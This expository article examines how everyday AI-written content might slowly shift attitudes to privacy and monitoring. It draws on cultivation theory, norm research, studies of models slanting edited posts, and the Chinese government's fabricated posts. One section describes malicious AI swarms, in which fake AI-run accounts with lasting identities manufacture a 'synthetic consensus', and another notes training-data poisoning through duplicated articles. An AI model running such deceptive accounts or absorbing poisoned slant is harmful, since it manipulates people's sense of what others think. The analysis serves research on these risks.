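# Slow attitude drift from everyday AI-generated content

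## What slow attitude drift means

Slow attitude drift is a change in what a population approves of or considers normal that builds up over years and that nobody can trace to any single message. Communication scholars long ago suspected television of causing it. Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to a consistent body of stories gradually shapes what viewers believe about the world. AI-written text has revived the question. Much of it is unremarkable and makes no argument, such as short fiction, neighbourhood posts and filler articles, but enough of it might still change what people consider normal, especially about privacy, monitoring and AI.

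In an invented short story, a parcel goes missing from the hallway of a block of flats. A tenant accuses the student across the landing, and the two stop speaking. Then the landlord checks the hallway camera's recording, which shows the courier pushing the parcel behind a radiator. The tenant apologises, the student makes tea, and nobody remarks on the camera.

A reader of this one story learns only that an imaginary landlord had a camera, and she can go on disliking cameras as before. Suppose, though, that over five years she reads a thousand such stories, on different sites and under different names, in which a recording or tracking device solves a problem and no character minds. None of them contains a claim she could dispute. She may still get the impression that hallways generally have cameras and that tenants generally don't object, though her experience of her own hallway and neighbours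 may prevent this.

*Engineering social change using social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020) describes norms as "hypotheses repeatedly tested against observations". A hotel guest who reads that other guests reuse their towels also notices the heap of used towels on the housekeeping cart. Outside information has more influence where people can't make such checks. The paper's example is household energy use, because hardly anyone knows how much their neighbours consume. Hallway cameras fall between the two, since a tenant can see whether her own building has one but will find it much harder to tell whether the people upstairs resent it.

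Stories like the one about the parcel are ambient content, meaning material that people come across in passing and that makes no explicit argument about the topic in question. A text can be ambient on one topic and still argue about another. For example, an article urging tenants to insure their parcels is ambient on cameras if it mentions them as a matter of course.

Explicit persuasion is easier to study than slow drift because it has a claim, a target, and a before and after. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared the moral judgments of people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot with those of a control condition, and still found a shift 14 days later. The researchers knew which conversation each participant had had and what it was supposed to do, but nobody has the equivalent information about someone who has read a thousand stories.

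Potter (2011), in *Conceptualizing Mass Media Effect*, sorts media effects by their shape over time. A person's baseline can move gradually, which is slow drift. It can also jump and stay at the new level, or change briefly and return within days, which is what most laboratory experiments find. Or it can stay level while becoming harder to shift, as when someone who already accepts cameras grows surer of it. Potter adds that a baseline may move for a long time without any observable sign. That may well be true, but no evidence could refute a claim about a change that never shows up, so the term is only useful for changes that a good enough survey could in principle detect.

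In the Arab News opinion column *Slowpaganda*, Mai Anati uses the title word to describe influence that accumulates instead of persuading people directly. The column includes no measurements.

### Facts, attitudes and perceived norms

"Attitude drift" loosely covers changes in at least three different things. The first is a belief about a fact, such as a tenant's estimate of how many blocks of flats in the city have a hallway camera. The second is a personal attitude, meaning what someone approves or disapproves of, such as whether the tenant finds it acceptable for a landlord to install one. The third is a perceived norm, meaning what someone believes most other people do or approve of, such as whether the tenant thinks most neighbours find it acceptable.

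Any one of the answers can change without the other two changing. If the tenant had guessed that a third of the city's blocks have cameras and reads that two thirds do, she corrects her guess but may dislike cameras as much as ever. If a thief takes her bicycle, she may start wanting a camera without revising her estimate of how many there are or of what the neighbours think. And if the landlord announces a camera at a residents' meeting and nobody speaks up, she may conclude that she is the only one who minds and stop saying so, even though she still minds.

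If everyone else at the meeting kept quiet for the same reason, the building's residents now live by a norm that few of them support. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Prentice and Paluck cite a campus where most students had private misgivings about heavy drinking but believed that other students strongly approved of it. According to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, people's perceptions of norms rarely match the actual rates of behaviour around them.

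Facts and norms can overlap. Researchers usually count as norms both beliefs about what people do (descriptive norms) and beliefs about what people should do or approve of (prescriptive norms), so "most landlords install cameras" is both a factual estimate and a descriptive norm. For slow drift, the important distinction is between what the tenant thinks and what she believes everyone else thinks.

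There is some evidence outside thought experiments that people's perception of social support can change without their own attitudes changing. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017) followed 1,063 people through five survey waves around the June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage in the United States. After the ruling, respondents perceived more social support for gay marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. In a separate controlled experiment, however, both perceptions and attitudes shifted among people who read that a favourable ruling was likely.

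*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a similar split from a year-long experiment with 480 people in 12 Rwandan communities. Half the communities listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and the other half to one about health. The reconciliation audience was no more convinced than the health audience that marriage between groups contributes to peace, which Paluck counts as a personal belief. But it was more likely to reject advising its children to marry within their own group, which she counts as a social norm.

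One can doubt that classification. What a person would tell her own children looks rather like a personal attitude, and the item most directly about other people, whether there is mistrust in the community, showed no reliable difference between the audiences. Staub and Pearlman questioned the norm measures soon after publication, and *What's in a Norm?* defends them with further experimental and survey evidence. Wording matters because asking people "would you mind a camera?" and asking them "would your neighbours mind?" may give opposite answers about whether anything has drifted.

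Perceived norms may also change by a different route from attitudes. Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms* summarises an experiment that Eric Arias ran in a small Mexican community in 2013 with an audio drama against domestic violence. Residents who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting became more likely to see such violence as socially unacceptable in their community. Arias detected no effect on residents who received the same drama privately on a CD. Perhaps people change what they believe their neighbours think only when they know their neighbours have heard the message too. Someone reading the parcel story alone on a phone is more like the residents who got the CD, which is a reason for caution about the thousand stories.

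### Deliberate and undirected drift

Even if stories helped soften attitudes to hallway cameras, the source of those stories would still matter.

In deliberate drift, someone plants the content to shift attitudes. A camera manufacturer might commission ten thousand variations on the lost parcel, or a government might do so before introducing a surveillance law. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate method, in which groups of AI-run accounts with lasting identities become established in online communities, vary their tone and gradually shift the conversation. The aim would be a "synthetic consensus", the illusion that most people already agree. The paper presents this as a harm that may occur under certain conditions.

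Two terms for such activity overlap. Astroturfing is organised activity made to look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people, for instance when the manufacturer pays strangers to post as contented tenants. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower term from Facebook's rules, for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who they are or that they are connected. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) applies the term to accounts and pages that work together to deceive other users about who they are and what they are doing. Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) separated operations that typically seek to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal from lesser deception aimed mainly at amplification. The current definition in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* no longer mentions public debate. It depends on whether false identities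 are central to the operation and whether the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic.

None of these definitions depends on what the posts say, and Meta states that it enforces its rule "agnostic of content or ideology". A manufacturer that published all ten thousand stories under its own name would therefore be attempting deliberate drift, but it would not be astroturfing or breaking Meta's rule.

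In undirected drift, nobody intends the result. The slant comes from the models or from commercial habit. For example, an editor at a website that earns money by the page view may want a short story with a tidy ending, and a surveillance recording can end a quarrel in one sentence where a conversation between neighbours would take a page. A thousand editors could choose the recording for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

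Language models can introduce a leaning into text they edit without being asked to, and this is now well documented. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the posts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism, and these directions were largely similar across models from different companies.

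A distortion doesn't have to favor one side, though. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument from a given position on a five-point scale, then had the same model identify that position in a fresh session. Across 112 debate propositions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70 percent of the time under default settings. GPT-5.4 recovered a plain "agree" in about 15 percent of trials and a plain "disagree" in about 14 percent. One common error was to turn moderate positions on either side into strong ones. That would make a debate sound angrier, but because the shifts go in opposite directions, they would largely cancel out in a population's average. The study also measured drift in a message between writer and reader, and did not test whether the reader's own attitude changes.

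Deliberate and undirected drift require different evidence. To establish deliberate drift, investigators look for signs of an operator, such as shared control of accounts, payments, or suspiciously similar timing. If they find an operator, a platform can remove the network. Undirected drift has no operator, so the evidence for it comes from a content audit, which systematically counts what a large sample of texts portrays and how, ideally in comparison with similar texts by human writers. Removing accounts would not fix this kind of drift. Developers would have to train the models differently, or platforms and editors would have to instruct them differently. Neither finding an operator nor auditing content shows that any reader changed their mind, which requires a separate study of readers.

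Some cases fall between deliberate influence and undirected drift. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Grok, the AI model on the social network X, supplied context that matched a post's stance on abortion more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. They traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model. The outputs alone don't show whether anyone at X wanted that result. Deliberate campaigns can also contribute to undirected drift. Schroeder and colleagues point to pro-Kremlin networks that duplicate articles across hundreds of sites with few visitors, apparently so that AI developers' web crawlers will collect them as training data. A model trained on these articles could then repeat their slant to users who have no connection with the campaign.

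### Exposure and effect size

Exposure means how much of a given kind of content a person sees, as distinct from how much is published, and the two can differ enormously. Schroeder and colleagues recount that in the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Similarly, an estimate of how much of the web AI has written doesn't measure how much of that writing people read. Potter uses "exposure" more widely, to include people who pick up elements of a message second-hand. Such indirect influence is real, but it is better to count it separately, because otherwise nearly everyone would count as exposed to nearly everything.

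Effect size measures how large a difference is, not how confident one can be that it exists. A common measure is the correlation r, which is 0 when two things have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together perfectly. If half of all tenants read many camera stories and half read few, and half of all tenants accept cameras, an r of .05 would mean that 52.5 percent of the heavy readers accept them, compared with 47.5 percent of the light readers. This correlation wouldn't show that the reading caused the difference.

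Psychologists disagree about whether a difference like that deserves attention. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* treats a reliably estimated r of .05 as very small for explaining single events but "potentially consequential in the not-very-long run", because small effects can add up. A tiny effect from one story doesn't settle what a thousand would do, though, because the effects may fade. If each story moves a reader by a hundredth of a point on a 100-point scale of acceptance and nothing fades, a thousand stories move her ten points. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between stories, the total never exceeds a tenth of a point, however many she reads. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues more generally that the classic argument for accumulation rests on assumptions psychological research is unlikely to meet, and that a long-term effect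 can turn out smaller than the one observed at a single moment. *Not all effects are indispensable* likewise urges researchers to weigh whatever might amplify a small effect against whatever might counteract it.

### Where the views part

There are four competing views of how everyday AI content affects attitudes. The first is that people learn what is normal from stories they encounter repeatedly, even if none of the stories argues for it. The second is that organised campaigns can use cheaply produced text and false identities to make a minority view look ordinary. The third is that AI systems cause drift that nobody intends, because very many people now read and write through a few models with similar leanings. The fourth is that everyday AI content changes attitudes little, because people see less of it than its volume suggests and have stronger influences in their lives.

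These views are partly compatible. Someone could accept the first for television and the fourth for AI-written articles that hardly anyone opens. They part on six questions:

- How much AI-written material do people actually read?
- Does it lean in one direction on matters such as monitoring, or do its leanings cancel out?
- Can stories that contain no argument change perceived norms or personal attitudes?
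- Have attitudes to privacy, monitoring and AI in fact moved in recent years, and which way?
- Can investigators detect a campaign that consists of harmless-looking posts?
- Can surveys separate a slow change in a population from everything else that happened in the same years?

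## The case that repeated stories teach people what is normal

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed cultivation theory when three networks dominated American television and adults reported watching about three hours a day. He was more interested in what people take for granted after thousands of hours of programmes, most of which they have forgotten, than in whether they imitate what they see. Much of the public worry about television concerned imitation, such as a child starting a fight after seeing one on screen. In *Living with Television* (1976), he and Larry Gross compared television with religion, which had long given societies shared stories that dramatised their norms.

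On this account, fiction matters as much as news. Gerbner, Gross and colleagues argued in *Trends in network television drama and viewer conceptions of social reality* (1980) that factual reports give an audience a selective picture of what exists, while drama shows how things work and why. The parcel story, for example, shows a hallway camera ending a quarrel and leaving nobody worse off.

### Counting the stories and questioning the viewers

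Gerbner's research programme, Cultural Indicators, combined three kinds of study. Institutional process analysis examines the pressures that affect how media organisations select, produce and distribute their material, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. Message system analysis counts what recurs across a whole body of programmes. Cultivation analysis compares the beliefs of people who watch a lot of television with those of people who watch little.

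The study of institutions explains why programmes by hundreds of different writers might carry the same lesson. Gerbner and his colleagues saw television drama as close to an assembly-line product, made to a few formulas for the largest possible audience. If they were right, viewers absorbed much the same thing whichever channel they watched.

To find out what the formulas were, Gerbner and colleagues videotaped a week of the networks' prime-time and weekend-daytime drama each year, usually in the autumn. Between 12 and 16 coders trained for about four weeks, and two pairs then coded each programme independently. The team measured agreement as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so a score of zero meant that the coders agreed no more than they would have by chance. By the end of 1979 the team had data on 1,674 programmes and 4,785 major characters.

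The coders recorded only overt physical force that hurt or killed someone, or credibly threatened to. They included slapstick and accidents because someone chooses to put an accident in a script. A yearly index added the percentage of programmes with any violence, twice the number of violent incidents per programme, twice the number per hour, the percentage of major characters who committed or suffered violence, and the percentage who killed or were killed. The index changed little as old series ended and new ones began. In 1979 it was 174, compared with a thirteen-year average of 178.

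Prime-time violence also fell unevenly. Six older women suffered violence for every one who committed it, while older men were slightly more likely to hurt others than to be hurt. A viewer of any one episode would see an unlucky older woman. The lesson about who has power in the world appears only across many episodes, which is what Gerbner meant by a message system.

The researchers then compared the television world with the real one. From 1969 to 1976, 64 percent of major characters in prime-time drama committed or suffered violence, while official figures for 1970 showed 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. The researchers based survey questions on such gaps. For one question, respondents estimated their chances of being involved in some kind of violence in a given week as either "about one in ten" or "about one in a hundred". One in ten is the "television answer", although even one in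 a hundred is well above the crime figures. The researchers grouped respondents by daily viewing and subtracted the percentage of light viewers who gave the television answer from the percentage of heavy viewers who did. They called the result the cultivation differential.

Gerbner and colleagues argued that experiments were unsuitable because nearly everyone had lived with television to some extent, which left no unexposed control group, and because viewing in an experiment is unlike viewing at home. They added that stability might itself be an effect of television, which a before-and-after design would record as no effect. If light viewers have also absorbed television's lessons from the culture around them, the differential between heavy and light viewers understates television's total influence. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help interpret a differential of zero, which fits an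 all-pervading influence and no influence equally well.

### Estimates, values and what comes to mind

Later researchers separated two kinds of cultivated belief. First-order effects concern estimates that someone could check, such as the proportion of crimes that are violent, and second-order effects concern values, attitudes and broad beliefs. *Cultivation and the dual process of dangerous and competitive worldviews* (Abdallah and Jöckel, 2022) reviews evidence of both. One study it discusses, by Markus Appel, found that people in Germany and Austria who watched more fiction believed more strongly that the world is just. Appel connected this with the fact that good characters usually win in fiction, as they do in the parcel story.

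The psychologist L. J. Shrum proposed different mechanisms for the two. When an interviewer asks how common violent crime is, hardly anyone knows the figure, so people estimate. If examples come to mind easily, they assume that the thing is common. Heavy viewers have more examples available, many of them fictional, and few people sort their memories by source before they answer. Heavy viewers also tend to answer such questions faster, which fits this account.

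Values work differently in Shrum's account. People form or adjust them while watching, so the experience of watching matters more than the moment when someone asks about them. Abdallah and Jöckel report that experimental manipulations at the point of recall have had minimal effects on second-order judgements, which instead vary with how absorbed the viewer becomes in the story. This makes the theory harder to extend to filler text. A reader who skims a dull story about a parcel may remember one more example of a hallway camera without being absorbed enough to think differently about whether landlords should have them.

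Perceived norms are probably a kind of estimate. A tenant who has never discussed cameras with her neighbours has to estimate how many would object from whatever examples she can recall. Stories about a thousand fictional tenants who didn't object might well affect that estimate, even if her own view of cameras never changed. Shrum's mechanism therefore suggests that slow drift, if it happens, would show up first in what people believe about everyone else.

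Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory is another account of the learning process. Bandura held that people learn by watching what others do and what happens to them afterwards. The overview chapter *Cultivation Theory* recommends his theory for explaining both short-term and long-term media influence. The theory doesn't depend on a large body of similar stories, though repetition would give the reader more chances to learn.

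### Mainstreaming and resonance

By 1980 Gerbner's team had concluded that television doesn't push everyone the same way. They proposed mainstreaming, in which the views of different groups converge among heavy users of the same media. They found this pattern in an index of mistrust built from three survey questions, including whether most people would take advantage of you if they got the chance. Overall, heavy viewers were slightly more mistrustful (r = .12). Non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents to begin with, but heavier viewing went with less mistrust among them (r = −.10) and more among white respondents. As a result, heavy viewers in the two groups were closer in their level of mistrust than light viewers were.

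The team found a similar pattern for alienation, which they measured by agreement with statements such as that the average person's lot is getting worse. Respondents who had attended college were the least alienated, and among them alienation rose with viewing even after the researchers controlled for eight other characteristics at once (r = .14). The corresponding correlation was close to zero (−.03) among people who had not finished high school, who already held the view they might have picked up from television.

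The team used the term "resonance" for a different pattern, in which television has more influence on people whose own circumstances match what they see. Residents of high-crime areas, for instance, seemed especially responsive to television's picture of a dangerous world. A tenant whose parcels keep disappearing might similarly take more notice of stories in which someone uses a camera to find the thief.

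Mainstreaming and resonance can lead to opposite predictions about the same people. Residents of high-crime areas are presumably more fearful than average even without television. Mainstreaming implies that heavy viewing should lower their fear towards everyone else's level, while resonance implies that it should raise their fear further. Gerbner and colleagues offered no rule for predicting which would happen.

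### What a correlation of .107 amounts to

Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, give the best available estimate of the size of cultivation effects. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, combined 460 effect sizes from 66 independent samples and found an average of .123. In 2021 the same researchers combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 samples, covering five decades of research on television, and found an average of .107. The television average stayed within a fairly narrow range across those decades, even as cable, recorders and streaming changed television.

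Squaring the correlation of .107 gives about .011, so the amount of television people watch accounts for roughly 1.1 percent of the variation in their answers. If a question split the population evenly, about 55 percent of the heavier-viewing half would give the television answer, compared with about 45 percent of the lighter-viewing half, so one person's answer is a poor guide to how much television they watch.

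A shift too small to notice in any individual can still matter for a population. Suppose the correlation is entirely causal and linear. If everyone's viewing rose by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people vary, the average belief would move by about 0.1 standard deviations. Suppose also that acceptance of cameras follows a bell curve, and that only tenants more than two standard deviations above the original average would petition their landlord for one. The shift would raise their share from 2.3 percent of tenants to 2.9 percent. In a city with a million tenants, that is about 6,000 more petitioners, an increase of a quarter. On a question that splits the population evenly, the same shift would turn 50 percent into 54, enough to decide a residents' vote.

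This arithmetic assumes that everybody moves by the same amount and that people remain as different from one another as before. But mainstreaming is the claim that people's views become more alike. If the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations while the spread of opinion narrows by 5 percent, the share of tenants above the threshold is still 2.3 percent, so there are no additional petitioners. Anyone who relies on both mainstreaming and the large effect of small shifts at the extremes needs to check that the first doesn't cancel the second. The gain in the middle of the distribution would remain, because the evenly split vote would still move to about 54 percent.

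There are also reasons to be cautious about the meta-analyses. In the television research, smaller samples produced larger effects. This often happens when journals favor striking results, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Questionnaires also produced larger effects than other ways of collecting data. More fundamentally, pooling 406 samples makes the average more precise but does not establish causation. If anxious people watch more television in every sample, the pooled average partly reflects their anxiety rather than an effect of television.

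For social media, Hermann and colleagues found smaller effects when studies measured active use, such as posting, and larger effects in younger samples and for exposure to specific types of content. The result for active use might offer the theory some support, because people generally encounter ambient content while scrolling rather than posting. The larger effects for specific content fit the theory less well. They could mean that particular material influences people more than the general flow of content does, or that people seek out what they already agree with.

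### The critics and the replies

In a 1979 study, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald interviewed people in high- and low-crime areas of Toronto and found, as Gerbner had, that heavy television viewers were more afraid. But people in the more dangerous areas also watched more television, and the overall relation between viewing and fear disappeared once Doob and Macdonald accounted for neighbourhood crime. Gerbner's team replied that heavy viewers in the high-crime part of the city were still more fearful than light viewers there, which the team interpreted as resonance. They thus defended an effect for some people in some places, but conceded that the simple comparison of heavy and light viewers had partly measured where people lived.

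In 1980, Michael Hughes extended the objection to other characteristics. Gerbner's early analyses had usually controlled for one characteristic at a time, comparing heavy and light viewers of similar age, then those of similar education. But if heavy viewers are on average both older and poorer, matching them on age alone leaves the difference in income. When Hughes applied the controls together, much of the apparent cultivation disappeared. Gerbner and colleagues accepted that the overall association between viewing and alienation seemed to disappear under simultaneous controls. They replied that an overall figure near zero can hide real effects within groups, and cited college-educated respondents as an example. A small overall correlation between viewing and mistrust remained after all the controls.

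Paul Hirsch went further in a series of papers in 1980 and 1981, reanalysing the same national surveys and looking separately at people at the two ends of the viewing scale. People who watched no television tended to be more fearful and alienated than light viewers, although the theory implies that they should be the least fearful and alienated. Gerbner's team replied that non-viewers were a small and unusual group. The exchange grew heated, and included an article titled "A Curious Journey into the Scary World of Paul Hirsch" and, later, a "Final Reply to Hirsch".

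Hirsch's most damaging charge was that mainstreaming and resonance made the theory impossible to disprove. The 1980 report partly supports him, since it says that both positive and negative correlations within subgroups "can be taken as evidence of cultivation". The charge is fair for resonance as the team used it, but mainstreaming can be made testable. Researchers would have to establish the television answer by counting programmes before they survey anyone, name the groups they expect to converge, and predict that heavy viewers in each group will be closer to that answer. If the groups converged on a different answer or moved apart, the prediction would be wrong.

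In *Cultivation Theory and Research* (1994), W. James Potter criticised how researchers measured viewing. He reported that they had always relied on viewers' own accounts of how much they watched, never on direct observation. Different ways of asking also agreed poorly. When Hawkins and Pingree had people keep a viewing diary and rate how often they watched each type of programme, the two measures correlated weakly for everything except cartoons, and even there only at .46. Researchers also set their own cutoffs between light and heavy viewing, so a person who watches three and a half hours a day is a heavy viewer in one of the studies Potter reviewed and a medium viewer in another. A researcher who can choose the cutoff may, even without meaning to, pick the one that gives the clearest result.

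Defenders of the theory can answer that self-reports need only rank people roughly correctly by how much they watch, and that random errors in measuring viewing would normally make a real correlation look smaller. Both points are sound, but the second depends on the errors being random, and they may not be if people who feel gloomy about the world also exaggerate their viewing hours. The problem would be far worse for AI-written stories, since a reader who can't tell which stories a model wrote can't report how many she has read.

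Most of the evidence comes from cross-sectional surveys, which question each person once and so can't show whether television makes people fearful or fearful people stay at home and watch television. Gerbner's team, however, followed 349 pupils in New Jersey from one year to the next and reported that heavy viewers became markedly more apprehensive. Abdallah and Jöckel also describe an experiment by Kim in which participants watched reality television either with or without a competitive, rags-to-riches element. The results supported a causal effect on belief in economic mobility, though such an experiment is weak evidence about the effects of decades of ordinary viewing. Other researchers have used the fact that television reached different places at different times, or have compared violence on American television with public fear year by year from 1972 to 2010.

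The most obvious objection today is that people no longer watch the same television. Gerbner assumed that people watched whatever was on, but viewers now choose from thousands of programmes, and much of what they see isn't television. Abdallah and Jöckel reply that choice hasn't made media use fully individual, and that people still meet broadly consistent messages across television, streaming and social media. The 2021 meta-analysis partly supports both sides. Total viewing had a stronger effect than viewing of particular genres, as Gerbner would have expected, but the effect of total viewing has weakened over time.

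### Television, authoritarianism and support for Trump

Within this research, the studies of political attitudes are the most relevant to the question about ambient content. In 1982 Gerbner's team reported that the views of liberals and conservatives differed less among people who watched a lot of television than among those who watched little. Heavy viewers tended to call themselves moderates but lean conservative on free speech, minority rights and sexuality. Later studies of teenagers in Argentina and the United States associated heavy viewing with more authoritarian values.

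Morgan and Shanahan (2017), in *Television and the Cultivation of Authoritarianism*, asked whether ordinary programming had helped make viewers receptive to Donald Trump. They focused on entertainment that "carries no explicit political messages", rather than news or campaign coverage. In May 2016 they surveyed 1,053 Americans online. To measure authoritarianism without mentioning politics, they asked which of two qualities is more important in a child, using pairs such as curiosity and good manners, or independence and respect for elders. They also asked how many hours people watched, on any device, during each part of the day.

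The results fitted a chain in which heavier viewing went with more authoritarian answers, which in turn went with support for Trump. The hallway-camera argument has the same form: people absorb a general sense of how the world works from stories, and it later affects how they respond to a question those stories weren't about. But the survey took place over three days, so it can't show which came first. People who value obedience may simply prefer television. The respondents also came from a commercial panel with quotas for sex and age. They reported watching about seven hours a day on average, a figure Morgan and Shanahan acknowledge may be somewhat inflated.

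Much of the later work comes from the same group of researchers. Michael Morgan joined Gerbner's project as a research assistant in 1976, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a co-author of both meta-analyses, a 2023 replication of the Trump study, a 2025 paper that compares the mainstreaming of political attitudes across 40 years, and the 2026 essay "Cultivation at 50". Shared authorship doesn't make a result wrong, but a replication by researchers who disagree with the theory would be stronger evidence than another by those who developed it, especially because the results depend so much on the choice of controls.

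The journal *Mass Communication and Society* invited seven scholars to respond to the anniversary essay. In one response, *Cumulative Exposure*, Daniel Romer of the Annenberg Public Policy Center says that mainstreaming is one of the theory's most important features and that cultivation researchers have yet to appreciate it fully. If Romer is right, the average of .107 may be the wrong number to argue about, because an average across groups that move in opposite directions can be small even when the groups draw noticeably closer.

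### Volume, consistency and time

Cultivation requires a large volume of stories, a consistent pattern across them, and exposure over years. Someone who accepts the theory has reason to expect AI-written stories to meet all three conditions. Models can produce stories at almost no cost, so supply is unlikely to limit volume. Consistency could come from the small number of models writing the stories, much as Gerbner traced it to a few networks using a few formulas. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shared many leanings. AI-written text may also become so ordinary that people read it throughout their lives without choosing it, as Gerbner's viewers watched whatever the networks were showing.

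Each of these expectations could fail. Publishing many stories doesn't guarantee readers, and similar models might still write about cameras in different ways. Gerbner's own theory also complicates the case for drift. In *Television Violence, Victimization, and Power*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) described television as an institution that mainly maintains and stabilises conventional values. Models learn to write from existing text, so their stories might likewise hold attitudes to surveillance where they were when that text was written. To produce drift, the stories would have to portray monitoring differently from what readers already see around them. A researcher could look for this with Gerbner's method, first counting how often characters in AI-written fiction object to a camera and then asking heavy and light readers how many of their neighbours would.

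## The case that organised campaigns can make a view look ordinary

Nobody planned the lessons that Gerbner found in television drama, but the organiser of a campaign can design every item to teach a particular lesson. A campaign's posts can also be more convincing than fiction. Readers know that the tenants in the parcel story don't exist, but a post on a residents' forum from someone who says she lives on the third floor looks like evidence about a real neighbour.

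The case for worrying about organised campaigns is that they can make a view look common more easily than they can persuade people of it. A tenant who dislikes hallway cameras can answer an argument in their favour. But to convince her that most of her neighbours are content with the cameras, a campaign only has to show her fake accounts posing as contented neighbours. If she then keeps her objection to herself, the next tenant sees one fewer objector and may keep quiet too. Once enough real tenants have fallen silent, the campaign could delete all its fake accounts and the cameras would still seem to have general support.

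On a small forum, a campaign might need only a few fake accounts. Suppose that 50 tenants post regularly, of whom 20 accept the camera and 30 don't. Eleven fake accounts in favour would make the split look like 31 to 30, though nobody has changed their mind. The fakes have to outnumber the real margin, so a forum with 50 million people and the same split would need more than ten million of them if readers saw everyone equally. But readers see whoever posts most and whatever the platform ranks highly, so a busy campaign could need fewer.

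### Swarms and synthetic consensus

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes much of the labour that used to limit such campaigns. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memory, share goals, vary their tone, adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. In UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder describes the danger as "the illusion that 'everyone agrees,' engineered at scale".

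Lasting identities would make ambient content useful to an operator. A tenant who has spent a year posting about the heating, a missing cat and the bins is more believable when she mentions that the camera found her parcel. A person once had to write all those posts. A model can now write them for a thousand invented tenants, and an operator can wait a long time before any of them mentions a camera.

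Varied wording also makes the accounts look independent. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes an older technique, "CopyPasta", in which operators repeatedly post the same human-written message. It exploits the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Language models can paraphrase the message so that it no longer looks copied. This helps a campaign that repeats an explicit claim. The parcel story only implies that tenants don't mind, so that is the most a reader could pick up through repetition.

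Independence matters because people learn from how many others agree. A newcomer learns something about the building if ten tenants have each thought about the camera and don't mind it. She learns nothing from ten posts written by one operator, but she may still count them as ten opinions. Schroeder and colleagues connect this with the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the combined judgement of many people can beat that of experts if they judge independently.

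For a swarm to change attitudes, people have to see its posts, take them as evidence of what others think, and then change what they say or approve of. Schroeder and colleagues are most convincing about how a swarm produces its posts. They also cite laboratory findings that language models can shift deep-seated beliefs, but those findings are about persuasion, and a synthetic consensus is supposed to work without persuading anyone. For the last step, they rely on the broad generalisation that citizens update their opinions based more on peer norms than on evidence.

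They also name several things that could limit the damage. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on news outlets whose identity they can verify. Platforms have a commercial reason to intervene if fake accounts drive users away, although they may stop once engagement has recovered. Users may also become suspicious of everything they read. That would make a synthetic consensus less convincing, but also a real one, and neighbours might dismiss a tenant with a sincere objection as a bot.

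Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst call earlier botnets "simple-minded" in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*. But governments and companies have long paid people to do by hand some of what a swarm might do, and investigators have examined several of these efforts closely.

### Government commenters in China

In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) found that the Chinese government's online commenters hardly argued with its critics. Journalists, scholars and Chinese internet users had believed for years that the government hired them to do so. They called the commenters the "50 cent party", after a rumoured fee of 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) per post. The researchers found that the commenters probably didn't receive this fee.

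In December 2014 an anonymous blogger leaked two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, and King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from the emails as their evidence. More than 200 government bodies, including the local sports and tax bureaus, had contributed over 99 percent of these posts. Nearly all the writers were government employees, and the researchers found no sign that they were paid extra.

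The researchers first read a random sample of 200 posts, none of which taunted a foreign country or took a side in a controversy. They estimated that about 80 percent of the posts in the whole archive were cheerleading, a category that included patriotic sentiments, inspirational quotations, thanks and celebrations. Another 14 percent offered praise or suggestions on uncontroversial subjects such as better housing. By contrast, in a sample of 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 cent party, 65 percent taunted or argued and only 5 percent cheered. The accusers had apparently mistaken people who liked to argue for paid posters.

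The posts came in bursts. More than 18,000 posts praising veterans and martyrs appeared around the Qingming festival, when families honour their dead. The festival has also been an occasion for protest. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district told the city government the same day that it had produced hundreds of posts about topics such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people who might otherwise organise.

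To see whether Zhanggong was typical, the researchers looked for similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties and found a similar mixture of 64 percent cheerleading and 8 percent taunting or argument. They then sent private messages to a sample of the suspected commenters, praising a comment and asking whether the writer had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known commenters from the leak and 19 percent of ordinary users.

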